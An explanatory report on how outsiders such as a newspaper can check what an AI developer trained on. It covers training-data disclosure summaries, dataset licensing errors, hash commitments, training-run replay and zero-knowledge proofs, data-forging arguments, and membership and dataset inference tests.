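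Many more summaries have appeared since. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 and graded 64 for *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that uses the same method. Small, open projects such as Apertus and the French company Pleias received the best grades. No graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above a C+ on either measure. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month, some about copyright compliance, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

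These grades describe the quality of the documents, and a well-written summary could still be false. Bria AI, which makes image generators, scored 87% and 95% in January. Its summary said that it trains only on licensed data, and the form requires few details about such data. The evaluators worked from the summary's text, so Bria would have received the same scores if it had also used unlicensed pictures.

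Orr raises a different objection, that even an accurate list of contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them, for example how its crawler decides which pages to collect first. The newspaper would need that explanation to contest a decision about its articles, but not to find out whether they are in the data.

### Labels that were wrong before the developer arrived

An honest developer can also publish a false account because the datasets it downloads are mislabeled. The best-known evidence is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023), in which machine learning and legal researchers traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, back to their creators and original licenses. They compared those licenses with the ones shown on the popular sites where developers download datasets. On those sites, license information was missing for more than 70% of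 the datasets, and error rates exceeded 50%.

The initiative's *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licenses themselves, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. Someone who assembles a dataset from news articles can attach an open license to it without the right to do so. A developer who then reports the dataset as openly licensed is repeating that label in good faith.

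Both audits came out before developers had to publish summaries in the EU or California, but the summaries have not fixed the problem. The EU form includes a warning that a free public dataset may contain protected works, but developers only have to name and link to large datasets, so an auditor would still have to trace the licenses.

### Looking up an article in open data

Some developers publish their training data, or the code to rebuild it, so a newspaper can look for its articles without asking anyone. Searching trillions of tokens is difficult. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that makes the fully open OLMo models, released OLMoTrace, which matches passages in a model's answer to the training documents that contain them, usually within seconds.

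OLMoTrace relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a given sentence are therefore next to one another in the list. To find them, the software compares the sentence with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With $N$ tokens this takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or about 42 for the roughly 4 trillion tokens behind the largest OLMo 2 model. OLMoTrace runs such searches on the model's answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and displays the documents they came from. A match shows that the words are in the data, but not that the document caused the model to write them.

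The newspaper can search the same kind of index for a few distinctive sentences from each of its articles, count the matches and look at the matching documents. Unlike the EU's list of domains, this search also finds the aggregator's copies, because it covers the whole dataset regardless of web address.

Exact search fails when a copy differs slightly. A common remedy is to break both texts into short overlapping runs of words and measure how many they share:

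$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in the two texts. A 500-word article has 496 runs of five words. If an aggregator changes one word in the middle, five runs no longer match, and the score is 491/501, or 98%, although a search for the whole article would find nothing. If the aggregator publishes only the first half, the score falls to about 50%. A paraphrase or translation scores close to zero.

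Whoever sets the cutoff for a match decides what counts as a copy. Shen and colleagues point to a US case in which a court let authors inspect OpenAI's training data. They warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact passages and miss the paraphrases and translations that the authors also care about.

### What is missing from the list

An auditor can more easily confirm that a developer used the data it listed than that it listed all the data it used. Suppose a developer names 40 datasets. An auditor can obtain the public ones and check that they match their descriptions. With enough access to the model, the auditor can also test whether it predicts text from those datasets better than similar text it was not trained on. If the developer also bought a private archive of news stories, trained the model on it, and left it off the list, the 40 datasets would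 still pass every check, and the auditor would have no reason to look for another.

Shen and colleagues describe these as problems of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the disclosed data that the developer actually used, and recall is the share of the used data that it disclosed. Testing recall requires some idea of what the developer might have left out.

The newspaper at least knows which articles to test for, and statistical tests on a model's outputs can sometimes detect the use of undisclosed data. But a positive result would not prove that the developer hid anything, because the model could have learned the same articles from copies in a web dataset on the list. The newspaper would have a stronger case with articles that appear in none of the 40 listed datasets, such as those that ran only in print.

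If a developer publishes a whole dataset, anyone can search it, but the search cannot show that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else. Membership access, in which the developer answers whether a particular item was in the training data, has the same weakness. The developer can falsely answer "no", and only someone with the actual training data could catch it. Cryptographic methods could bind a developer to a particular dataset before training starts, which would make it harder to substitute a cleaner one afterward.

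### Trade secrets and privacy

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals decide what to collect, and that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak. California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information that helps consumers choose between models.

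In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he reasoned that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but that xAI had not shown its own to be unusually sensitive. An appeals court heard the case on November 18, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

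The trade-secret objection is stronger against publishing a full dataset or the exact proportions of its sources, which competitors could copy, than against telling a newspaper whether its own articles are in the data. A competitor could still reconstruct much of a dataset by submitting millions of documents, so a developer would have a fair reason to limit membership queries to people who can show a claim to the text.

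Making training data searchable can also compromise privacy, since anyone could look up a person whose address appears in an old forum post. Even a tool that only confirms whether a post is in the dataset can reveal sensitive information if the post comes from a support group for people with a particular illness. Publishing the data also gives any newspaper articles in it to everyone who downloads it, and the developer cannot later delete those copies. Data owners who want to limit circulation may therefore prefer that an auditor inspect the data confidentially rather than have it published.

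Public disclosure is still useful when it is specific enough to be proven false. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted works would be true of almost any large model. But if a developer denies having used a newspaper's domain, a former employee or documents from a lawsuit could later contradict the denial. The Apertus summary was specific enough for outsiders to tell that version 1.5 still relied on an old list of opt-outs.

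Few readers will do this kind of checking themselves. Shen and colleagues suggest designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. They are skeptical that consumers will put much pressure on developers, because most large models are trained on as much of the web as possible and a customer who objects may have no good alternative. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, is more hopeful that disclosure will help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. A newspaper needs only a domain list, or truthful confirmation that a developer trained on its articles, to know which developer to approach.

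## Training records that an auditor can re-check

A developer could disclose one dataset and train on another. To rule this out, an auditor needs a record that ties the data to the finished weights and that the developer can't change without detection. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such a record, which differ in the resources they require and in whom the auditor still has to trust.

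### Committing to a dataset

A *commitment* fixes the contents of a dataset without publishing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files that share one. If a developer publishes a hash of its dataset before training, it can't later pass off a different dataset as the original.

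With a single hash of everything, the auditor would need the entire dataset to check one article. A hash tree avoids this. Suppose a dataset has four documents, whose hashes are 12, 35, 58 and 91 (real hashes are far longer). The developer sorts the hashes, combines them in pairs, and then combines the results:

$$A = H(12, 35), \qquad B = H(58, 91), \qquad \text{root} = H(A, B)$$

The developer publishes only the root of the hash tree. If one of the newspaper's articles has the hash 58, the developer can prove that the article is in the dataset by handing over the hashes 91 and $A$. The newspaper computes $H(58, 91)$, combines it with $A$, and checks that the result matches the published root. For a billion documents, the proof needs only about 30 hashes.

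Suppose a second article has the hash 47. In a sorted list, it would have to come between 35 and 58. The developer proves that 35 and 58 are in second and third place, so 47 cannot be between them. A dishonest developer could still have put 47 out of order, after 91, so someone has to check that the list is sorted. They need only the hashes to do this, not the text.

This proof does not rule out training on a lightly edited copy. If an aggregator changes one comma in the second article, the copy's hash might be 83, and the developer can train on the copy and still correctly prove that 47 is absent. Stripping punctuation before hashing would catch this copy, and hashing each paragraph separately would catch copies with some paragraphs intact, but neither would catch a paraphrase. An auditor with permission to read the dataset can instead search it for near-copies and use the root to confirm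 that it is the dataset the developer committed to.

The root doesn't show that the developer trained on that dataset. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) therefore puts the training procedure into the tree along with the data, and the developer signs the root. An auditor can then repeat the training and compare the resulting network with the developer's. This assumes that the same inputs always produce the same weights, but hardware noise makes two runs end with slightly different weights, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

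### Replaying parts of a training run

Repeating a whole run also costs as much as the run itself. *Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the auditor repeat only parts of it. During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals, and logs the settings and the batches of data used between them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a public data trust use such logs to check that a developer had not also trained on data it scraped privately. For each part it tests, the auditor:

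1. loads a saved checkpoint;
2. trains it on the logged batches until the next checkpoint is due;
3. compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved, and rejects the log if the difference is larger than hardware noise would explain.

Suppose a developer trained on the newspaper's articles in $k$ steps and replaced them with other text in the log. If the auditor replays each step with probability $p$, and every false step fails the comparison, the chance of catching the developer is

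$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An auditor that replays 1% of training steps has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance if the developer falsified one. Replay therefore protects an archive much better than it protects a single article. Even 1% may be too high, because one article in a large batch might change the weights by less than the auditor's tolerance.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model, so they assumed a thief who would use less compute to fake a log than the original training took. Choi and colleagues wanted a method that also works against a developer willing to use more. Their *proof-of-training-data* requires the developer to hand over its data, code and checkpoints, and adds two checks.

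One check ties the starting weights and the order of the data to the dataset itself. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a random number $r$ of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed:

$$s = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), \dots, H(d_a), r)$$

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document scrambles the entire order, so if a developer later swaps out an article, its checkpoints won't match the new order.

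The other check relies on language models briefly overfitting to text they have just been trained on. At each checkpoint, the auditor measures how much better the model predicts the latest batches than text held back from training. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the expected improvement is missing. When the auditor samples 1% of the data, the new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, plus whatever is needed to replay suspicious parts.

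Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and found the same overfitting in models with up to 1 billion weights. Their checks exposed logs stitched together from two runs and logs that listed data the model had never been trained on. Data that the developer used but left out of the log was harder to find, because the auditor didn't know what text to test. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment of training, the overfitting check did not detect it. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and replaying the segment exposed the addition.

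The smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens of computer code. The newspaper's 10,000 articles would be about 10 million tokens and would look much more like the rest of the data than the code did. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations.

The auditor must also keep the developer's data and weights confidential and have hardware that can reproduce segments of the run. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes the same limit and lists proving that particular data was *not* used as an unsolved problem.

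### Logging every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checks into the training run. At each step, the software records compact fingerprints of the weights before and after, the optimizer's state (the optimizer is the procedure that updates the weights), and hashes of the batch. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. During training, it also replays a random sample of steps (1% in the main tests) and compares the results.

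The largest model tested had 2.02 billion weights. Training it took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory than usual. After training, an auditor can check the log for a given piece of text. The hashes work for fragments as well as whole documents, which should help the auditor find copies that an aggregator has only lightly edited.

In tests on smaller models, the software detected nearly every run in which the trainer had secretly added, removed or swapped enough data to corrupt the model's behavior (known as poisoning). That is encouraging for a newspaper with thousands of articles, but it doesn't show that the software would detect one hidden article.

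The program that writes the log runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy, imitate or modify it. They also describe a cryptographic replacement that would not need this assumption, but they used the disguised program because it is faster. The 19% figure depends on the disguised program.

The log begins with whatever starting weights the developer declares. If a developer continues training an older model, as the Apertus team did for version 1.5, the new log doesn't cover the data used to train the old weights. An auditor would need logs going back to the first model's random starting weights.

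### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. To prove a training step, the developer commits to the data and to the weights before and after the step. It then writes the step as a large system of equations and produces a proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The auditor checks the proof, usually within seconds, without repeating the step. The auditor has to trust the cryptography, but not the developer or the maker of the developer's chips.

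This could also help with edited copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the results of further calculations, which could in principle include a count of the documents in the hidden dataset that closely resemble a given article. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties its proof to a policy on which data the developer may use, so swapping in a forbidden sample makes the proof fail. Such a policy could exclude opted-out websites, provided that the developer's records of where the data came from are accurate.

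Producing these proofs is extremely slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor only because the software handles the model's layers one at a time.

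The largest models in the table below come from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *zkLoRA* proves steps of a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* works with finished models, and also cites the figure for Kaizen, an earlier system that proves ordinary training. The smallest model comes from *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proves steps of retraining without deleted data.

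| System | What the developer proves | Largest model shown | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of ordinary training | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion weights | Up to 4 minutes, plus up to 9 minutes for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on text the auditor chose | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |
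| zkUnlearner | One retraining step on 50 examples | A network with 4 hidden neurons | Just under 1 second |

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a zkLoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slowest rate Liao and colleagues measured, proving 10,000 such steps would take one graphics processor about 29 days, not counting the commitments. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning data, so it would not show whether the newspaper's articles were in the original model's training data.

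Liang and colleagues consider that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. With zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. An unusually good score on a newspaper article would suggest that the model memorized it. The proof guarantees that the score is correct, but it doesn't establish which data the developer used.

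Wang and colleagues set out to prove that a developer has retrained a model without certain items. The developer commits to the original dataset and to a list of bits, with $b_i = 0$ for each item it must leave out and $b_i = 1$ for the rest. Each retraining step then uses the gradient

$$\frac{1}{\hat{N}} \sum_i b_i \, \nabla L_i$$

where $\nabla L_i$ is the contribution of item $i$ and $\hat{N}$ is the number of items that remain. A zero cancels an item's contribution. The commitment to the dataset never changes, so the developer can't slip in new data while removing the old. An earlier system moved the hashes of deleted items to a separate list, which meant changing the dataset and the equations after every request. Neither system avoids the cost of retraining, and proving each step adds to it.

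### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program inside a *trusted execution environment*, an area that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to inspect or alter. Before training, the auditor reviews the training code and notes the hashes of the code and the committed dataset. The processor hashes what it loads, runs the training, and signs a statement linking those hashes to a hash of the final weights. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes.

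Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast but note that the auditor must trust both the hardware vendor and how it built the sealed area. Their comparison of overhead covers only cryptographic proofs, so it doesn't show how much secure hardware would slow the training of a large model.

The signed statement applies only to the run inside the sealed area. A developer could complete a clean run there, train a second model elsewhere on the newspaper's articles, and put the second model in its product. If the developer publishes the product's weights, anyone can compare their hash with the signed hash. If the model is available only through a website, the auditor also needs proof of which weights are running there.

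### The forging argument

A more basic objection to proving absence with a log is that different data can have the same effect on a model, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1. Each training example is a number, and each step moves the weight a tenth of the way toward the average of the batch. The batches {2, 8} and {4, 6} both average 5, so either one moves the weight from 1 to 1.4. A developer who trained on {2, 8} and has to show that it never used 8 can write {4, 6} in the log. An auditor who replays the step will get 1.4 and accept the log.

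Their argument for real models goes as follows:

1. A training step depends on a batch only through the average of its examples' gradients.
2. Different batches can have almost the same average. This becomes more likely as batches grow. If individual gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that the average of $b$ of them is at least $\varepsilon$ away from its expected value is at most $\sigma^2 / (b\varepsilon^2)$.
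3. Because of hardware noise, an auditor has to accept small differences when replaying a step.
4. The developer has every checkpoint, so it can look for a substitute for each batch that contains the unwanted item, without changing the weights.
5. The same weights, with a log that passes the audit, are therefore consistent both with using the item and with never using it.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's weights nor its training log can prove that an item was not used in training. An auditor has to verify the procedure that the developer actually ran.

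Their mathematical result is narrower than this conclusion may suggest, because it assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. Under those conditions, the developer can enlarge almost any dataset into one that a completely separate dataset could imitate, however strict the auditor's tolerance. This shows that forgeable datasets exist, but not that a developer could find substitutes for a particular newspaper's articles.

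Thudi and colleagues tested whether forging works in practice on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They picked an image to hide, sampled many batches of 1,000 other images, and kept the batch whose update came closest to the real one. The remaining difference was about one millionth, not counting hardware noise. The match was much worse with smaller batches.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) replies that an auditor can easily detect even the best existing forgeries because they don't match closely enough. There may be unlimited exact substitutes if examples can take any numerical value, but a developer needs substitutes that are valid data. In the toy example, {3.7, 6.3} has the right average but is useless if the data must be whole numbers. Text is similarly restrictive, because a document can't contain a fraction of a word.

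*The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that, under fairly general assumptions, a random draw is extremely unlikely to produce a suitable substitute unless someone has engineered the data. It also cites an earlier finding that tiny rounding errors can grow during training, which makes exact forgery unrealistic. Accidental or crude forgeries are therefore unlikely to succeed, but a developer could still engineer data or find a better search method. Thudi and colleagues expected an arms race between forgers and auditors.

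A more robust answer is to stop developers from choosing their batches. The method of Choi and colleagues uses the hash of the dataset to fix the order of the data. zkUnlearner picks batches with a *verifiable random function*, which produces numbers that look random and a proof that the developer didn't choose them. In an example from Wang and colleagues with 1,024 items and batches of 10, a developer free to choose could search more than $10^{23}$ batches for a substitute, but would get only 103 batches in each pass through the data with the random function.

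Wang and colleagues explain why zero-knowledge proofs also need this protection. A developer who knows that the batch {4, 6} imitates {2, 8} could retrain on {4, 6} and produce a valid proof of having done so. The developer would still have used 8 to choose the data, even though the model was never trained on it.

Random batches don't solve the problem of duplicates. If an aggregator's copy of an article remains in the dataset, it will change the weights in almost the same way as the original. The developer can then prove that it retrained without the original, even though the new model has still learned the text. Wang and colleagues therefore have the developer compare gradients and flag any item whose effect is very close to that of the deleted one. For the newspaper, this could reveal copies that a comparison of hashes would miss. They leave open what should happen to flagged items, partly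 because an item may belong to someone who wants it to stay.

### What has to be in place before training

Most of these methods come too late to help with the newspaper's complaint about the existing model. A developer has to publish its commitment and derive its seed from the data before training starts. The secure hardware and Liu and Sharma's logging software have to run during training. A commitment published today shows which dataset the developer has now, but not which one it used last year.

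Replay is a partial exception, because some developers keep the necessary records anyway. Choi and colleagues could test the existing Pythia models because EleutherAI, the group that trained them, had published checkpoints and the exact order of the data. But a developer that didn't fix its data order in advance could forge a log before the auditor arrives. A developer with complete records could in principle also create a zero-knowledge proof after training, but for a large language model this would take an impractical amount of computation. zkLLMPoT works on existing models, but proves only their scores.

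Before training its next model, a developer could at least publish the root of its dataset, then keep the checkpoints and batch order from the run. Both steps add little to the cost of training, and without them a later auditor would have to trust the developer's account of what the run used.

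## Testing a finished model for one owner's data

An outsider without training records has to look for traces of the data in the finished model. *Membership inference* tests statistically whether a particular item was in a model's training data, based on how the model responds to it. A newspaper can run this test without the developer's help if it can see the probability that the model assigns to each token. Researchers disagree about how much a positive result proves.

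### Loss as evidence

Training reduces a model's prediction error on the text it sees, so an unusually low error on an article suggests that the model has seen it. The usual measure is the *loss*. For a model $f$ and an article $x$ of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\ell(f,x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_f(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p_f$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the loss is about 2.3. If every token has a probability of 1/8, it is about 2.1.

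The auditor then chooses between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, $H_0$, the developer trained the model without the article. Under $H_1$, the developer trained it with the article. The simplest test rejects $H_0$ when the loss is below some threshold $\tau$, and two error rates describe how well it works:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \Pr[\ell(f,x) < \tau \mid H_0], \qquad \text{true positive rate} = \Pr[\ell(f,x) < \tau \mid H_1]$$

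The false positive rate is how often the test flags a developer that did not use the article. The true positive rate is how often it flags one that did. Lowering the threshold reduces both. Researchers often summarize a test by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random item from the training data above a random item from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that a test can beat chance on average and still be useless. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and used its loss on each image to guess whether the image was in that half. The guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test most confidently labeled as training data, only 48% had been used in training. They recommend reporting the true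 positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. A newspaper needs a test that performs well by this measure if it is going to make a public accusation.

Loss misleads because some text is easy to predict. A two-line weather report can have a low loss in a model that never saw it, while an investigation full of unusual names can have a high loss even after training. Carlini and colleagues correct for this by training many *reference models*, some with the item and some without, and recording the item's loss in each. They then calculate how much likelier the suspect model's loss is in one group than in the other:

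$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell(f,x) \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell(f,x) \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

This compares the article with itself, so its difficulty no longer matters. The price is training dozens of models similar to the suspect one.

### The objection of Zhang and colleagues

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody outside the developer can establish a test's false positive rate for a commercial model. They imagine a developer that has collected a newspaper's article and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is how often the test would wrongly flag the models this developer would produce after deleting the article. To measure it, the newspaper would have to train such models itself, but it doesn't know the rest of the data or the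 exact training procedure, and it couldn't afford the training even if it did.

Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes among texts that the model cannot have seen. Articles published after the model's training meet that condition, but they mention new events and people, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. One popular benchmark treats Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as training data and pages from after 2023 as unseen. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that a classifier based on word counts, with no access to a language model, identified 94.7% of the older pages at a false positive rate of 5%.

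In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct check on a similar benchmark. They replaced the older pages with other text from the same period, none of which the model had been trained on. A leading membership test still separated this text from the newer pages, with an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the text's date rather than whether the model had trained on it.

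A narrower comparison uses articles published just before and just after the model's cutoff date, because the two groups should differ little. It doesn't test older articles, and the official cutoff may be wrong. If the developer last crawled the newspaper a year before the cutoff, none of the tested articles would be in the training data, and the test would detect no use of the newspaper's articles even if the developer had trained on thousands of older ones.

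Unpublished drafts avoid the problem of dates, but a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, and once it is published, other web pages repeat details from it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps the reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, so the test would give a false positive, indicating that the model had trained on the books. A newspaper's scoop has the same problem if other outlets repeat its names and quotations.

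A developer could also challenge the test in court. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how an accused developer could find items that closely resemble the flagged ones but were certainly not in its training data, and show that the test flags them too. In experiments on image models, the false positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership tests can guide an investigation but should not be the only evidence in a prosecution.

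### Testing many articles at once

Zhang and colleagues' objection concerns proof, and it does not mean that the scores contain no information. Maini and colleagues accept that tests of single passages mostly fail, but argue that an owner usually cares about a whole collection. Their *dataset inference* combines weak evidence from many passages:

1. The owner supplies published texts that the developer may have used and comparable texts that were never published. An arbiter splits each set in two.
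2. On the first half, the arbiter runs many membership tests and fits a simple model that learns which scores best separate the published texts from the unpublished ones.
3. On the second half, the arbiter combines the scores in the same way and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Researchers tested this method on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Using 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training text from unseen text in every part of the dataset, with p-values below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had not used the texts, so a cutoff of 0.1 would lead to false accusations against about one in ten developers who had not used them. When the method compared two sets of unseen text, the p-values were above 0.5.

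The method needs unpublished texts that resemble the published ones in every relevant way, so the newspaper again faces the problem of drafts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the missing comparison texts with a language model, but notes that even slight differences between the generated text and the owner's writing can cause false positives. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) instead compares the suspect model with reference models known not to have been trained on the data. The paper describes this approach as unsuitable if the developer used less than half of the collection.

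### Evidence from controlled experiments

Researchers can measure both error rates properly when they know what a model trained on. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the largest such effort, applied Carlini and colleagues' method to language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of a web dataset and used 128 of them for each test. When the suspect model had trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70. In one comparison, training a small model on half as much text, with two passes instead of one, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

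Few newspapers could train 128 language models, so tests that need no reference models matter more in practice. *CheckMIABench* evaluates six of them on Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved the model at many points during training. Wang and colleagues took a copy saved partway through and compared text used before that point with text scheduled for later. Shuffling ensures that the two groups don't differ systematically, and word-count classifiers could not tell them apart. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the six tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

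These results might mean that training on a text once leaves no trace, or that tests that need little compute fail to find it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They took OLMo 2 1B, one of the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, and repeated a late stage of its training, covering 50 billion tokens, with a small part of the data replaced by new documents. The new documents were drawn from 7,814 pairs, nearly all of them real text and matched on source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair was added.

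The institute's released model served as a twin because it had been trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced parts. It is close to the model that Zhang and colleagues argue an outsider can never obtain.

Training on a document once did leave a trace. The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents, with the model trained on only one document in each pair. Training made each token of that document about 2% more probable on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that they rarely identified a particular one. Even with the partner for comparison, a test with a 1% false positive rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%, and also setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31%.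 Much of the improvement came from short texts. For scientific papers, the figure was still only 12.5%.

Suppose a developer used half of the newspaper's 10,000 articles and the newspaper could run the basic version of this test. The test would correctly flag about 190 of the 5,000 articles in the training data and miss about 4,810. It would also wrongly flag about 50 of the 5,000 articles that the developer hadn't used.

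For a collection, the outlook is much better. Let $d$ be the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% false positive rate, an auditor needs roughly

$$m = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

matched pairs, where the two numbers come from the normal distribution. With the twin, $d$ was 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. The number depends on which model the auditor has for comparison:

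| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 from just before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.77 | 13 |

Without a comparison model, the best test had an AUC of 0.57, which suggests that such tests miss a trace that is there. A newspaper investigating a closed model would not normally have any of the models in the table.

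It would also need matched articles that the developer had not used. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some scientific papers also made other scientific papers more probable, and this side effect was larger than the effect of inserting a particular paper. When they compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with unrelated forum posts, the test wrongly reported training more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not correct this error, because it affects all of them in the same direction. The experiment therefore supports dataset inference as a statistical method, but also Zhang and colleagues' warning about poor comparison texts.

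The test caught documents more often when the model had trained on them repeatedly, which helps a newspaper whose articles other sites have copied. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 6% of scientific papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. Also, 89% of the average effect remained after the later training that turned the model into an assistant. The experiment covered only one fairly small model and inserted the documents late in training, so results for a much larger model could differ.

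### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the owner to generate the comparison texts at random before publication. A *canary* is a random string that an owner places in data to detect later whether a model trained on it. Suppose the newspaper draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of every article page. The set of possible numbers, $\mathcal{X}$, has a billion members, each equally likely to be drawn. After a model's release, the newspaper measures the model's loss on these numbers, sorts them from lowest to highest loss, and claims that the model trained on its pages if its own number is among the first $k$.

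The false positive rate of this test follows from a short argument:

1. Assume that the model learned nothing from any text affected by the newspaper's choice of number. The draw then had no influence on the model.
2. The model puts the candidates in some order, and at most $k$ of them can be among the first $k$.
3. The newspaper was equally likely to draw any candidate, so the chance that it drew one of those is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.
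4. This is true of every model that the developer might have produced, so it is also true on average across them:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \Pr[\text{rank}(x) \le k \mid H_0] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The newspaper does not need to know anything about the training data or retrain the model. The test still works if the model is biased toward certain numbers, because the newspaper was no more likely to draw one of those than any other.

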